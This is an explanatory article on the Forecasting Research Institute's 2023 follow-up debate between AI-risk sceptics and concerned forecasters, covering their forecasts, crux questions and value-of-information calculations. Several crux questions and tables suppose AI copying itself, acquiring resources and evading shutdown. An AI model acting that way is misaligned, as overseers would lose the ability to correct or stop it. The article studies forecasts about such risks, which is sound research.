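### A second attempt with 22 people

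In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and a single subject. Eleven participants were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who in the XPT had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers began their search for the concerned group by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

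The format addressed several of McCluskey's complaints. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read the main arguments for concern and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

The main question was now whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

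| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. The forecasts moved slightly, and much of that movement had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments or the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Only one cited a reason closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

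### How much a question is worth

Participants were also supposed to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and collected quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each of the 33, participants estimated how likely an event was and what chance of catastrophe they would give if it happened. Their forecast if it didn't happen can be calculated from these two numbers and their overall forecast.

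Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if it does she will raise her forecast to 28%. If it doesn't, her forecast has to be:

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 15.7%

The value of the question is the amount of uncertainty its answer removes on average. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%:

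H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

value = H(0.20) − [0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157)]

With logarithms to base 10, this is 0.2173 − 0.2128, or 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.2173, so Alice's question scores about 2% of the maximum, which is high by this project's standards.

The table gives the median value of several questions to each group, as a share of the maximum. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

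| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI | 0.43% | 1.15% |
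| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year from 2023 | 0% | 0% |

Both groups would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Only the METR question was fairly informative to both. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 10%, but the answer was uninformative to the median sceptic. AI's recent successes in mathematics would therefore probably have done little to bring the two sides together.

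### How much of the gap a question could close

A question can be informative to both sides without making them agree. To measure agreement, Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all, and calculated how far apart each pair expected to be once the answer was known. The METR question did best. These are the forecasts of the pair in the middle of the ranking, who appear under the aliases Blake and Yael:

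| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Combining the two forecasts in the last row, by taking the geometric mean of their odds, gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

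0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The gap narrowed by one point. Rosenberg and colleagues, who use a logarithmic measure, put the reduction at 5.35%, or about 1.2 points.

If METR does find these abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart than they are now, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected gap shrinks only because Yael thinks the finding more likely than the combined forecast does, so she will probably be reassured. Almost all of the reduction comes from her:

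(0.315 − 0.222) × (30.5 − 19.4) ≈ 1.0 point

Two people can expect an event's outcome to bring them closer, as with Blake and Yael, only if they disagree on how likely the event is. But that disagreement can also lead them to expect the outcome to push them further apart. The median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates, and the median sceptic gave 3%. If the researchers don't, as the sceptics expect, the concerned group's median will rise to about 32%. This question was expected to widen the gap more than any other.

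Small values like these don't prove that anyone was stubborn, because someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance would contradict themselves by expecting more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if one question were likely to close most of the gap between the two sides, they would already disagree less. The organisers asked about each event separately, so nobody knows how far several surprises together would move either group.

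### Different starting points

The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when more intelligent humans arrived. Choosing between these starting points is another case of the reference class problem. Moving from the sceptics' final median of 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% would require evidence about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, and a few weeks of conversation are unlikely to supply that.

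The two sides largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They also gave fairly similar chances that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A commenter on the institute's summary objected that this could include people freely choosing to follow AI advisers, so the dates don't measure AI's power alone. Even so, a four-century difference suggests that the groups disagree mainly about what happens after AI overtakes people at most mental work.

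### Who has to prove what

Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while some of the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires six steps, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, its probability is about 12%. If survival requires six safeguards to hold, each with a 90% chance, the probability that at least one fails is about 47%. Neither set of assumptions looks unreasonable, and the estimate depends heavily on which outcome the forecaster treats as the default.

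One commenter on the institute's summary thought the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the historical record has to explain how it would happen, while sceptics can point to the record itself. A superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that supporters of an argument should trust it less if careful people spend many hours on it and still find it weak.

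A participant from the follow-up objected that the organisers had picked these people because they were sceptical. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics answered that their reaction was still informative, since they could have found flaws in their earlier thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points. People chosen for an extreme view will probably be harder to persuade than a random sample, but the XPT's superforecasters, who were not chosen for their views on AI, hardly changed their forecasts either.

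### How each side understood the other

In a survey at the end, the concerned group said the sceptics' best arguments were that killing everyone is very hard and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics said the concerned group's best arguments were that AI had improved faster than expected, that alignment is difficult and that competition discourages caution. These summaries mostly matched the arguments each side made for itself, so simple misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap.

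Another commenter pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right. Sceptics more often mentioned the argument that people should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely, which the concerned group emphasised much less. Some sceptics may have mistaken a claim that disaster was likely for a plea to be careful in case it happened.

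Relations were mostly good, though moderators occasionally stepped in when discussions became combative. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group. Blake, a sceptic, thought the concerned side spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". He wrote that the concerned side considered sceptics "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates".

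### Knowledge, effort and friends

Unequal familiarity with AI and uneven effort probably did limit debate in the XPT. Damien Laird, another participant, recalled that team members posted fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. But in the follow-up, sceptics had far more time and better-informed opponents, and their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. More knowledge might have changed some XPT participants' minds, but it seems to have had little effect on committed sceptics.

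Social ties are harder to rule out. Many XPT experts had links to effective altruism, and the organisers found the concerned participants in the follow-up partly through the same networks. Superforecasters are a community too, and the sceptics' most valuable question was about other superforecasters' opinions. The institute thinks people probably treat a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of new information rather than as pressure to conform, but it couldn't separate the two. The concerned group would learn something from a change of mind among superforecasters, but the median sceptic would learn nothing from one among alignment researchers.

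Alexander's reaction shows that a thoughtful person may give little weight to a disagreement like this. Before the results came out, he put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He recognised that he would want other people to defer to experts and superforecasters, but McCluskey's account of their arguments did not impress him, and he lowered his estimate only to 20–25%. He joked that he was following the example of the experts and superforecasters, who had refused to defer to each other.

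### Why accuracy so far doesn't settle it

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether the XPT's more accurate participants held different views about the long run. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades the 38 questions with known answers. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

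A weak link could still exist. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. The accuracy scores cover hydrogen and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and the experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions. Even a perfect record of forecasting AI benchmarks would be weak evidence that a forecaster is right about what will happen once AI has overtaken people, which is where the two sides differ most.

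The follow-up's questions should provide a better test of short-run accuracy in 2030, because the groups' forecasts differed so much. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release, and the median sceptic gave 10%. If this happens, the result will favour the concerned group by 8 to 1, and if it doesn't, it will favour the sceptics by 4.5 to 1. But for the median person in either group, the answer would provide no information about the risk of catastrophe, so it could show who understood AI policy better without changing anyone's mind about 2100.

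### Whether events persuade where arguments don't

The sceptics said they distrusted theory but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous AI. Early evidence for this was poor. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute went back to a few XPT forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten reports that most of them didn't want to change their forecasts. The Metaculus crowd, by contrast, raised its estimate of catastrophe from AI from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and July 2023. Alexander suggested that the groups differed because the news had mainly made AGI seem closer, while most people in the tournament already expected it by 2100 and disagreed about whether it would be dangerous.

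By spring 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP had raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts had. Several months of rapid progress seem to have narrowed the gap between the two groups, which the XPT's debates did not do. However, LEAP's superforecasters were also reading arguments and other people's forecasts, and arguments that sounded far-fetched in 2022 may have become persuasive because events supported them. The revisions were also about AI's effect on society, and views on that are easier to change than beliefs about extinction.

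The sceptics' conditional forecasts suggest that even strong evidence of danger from AI would leave their estimates far below the concerned group's. If METR found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, the median sceptic would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1%. If AI caused two separate incidents that killed large and growing numbers of people, the figure would be 1.3%. Either would be at least a tenfold increase, but the concerned group's median after the debate was 20%. The median sceptic gave a 5% chance that by 2030 the typical XPT superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more, while the median concerned participant gave a 30% chance.
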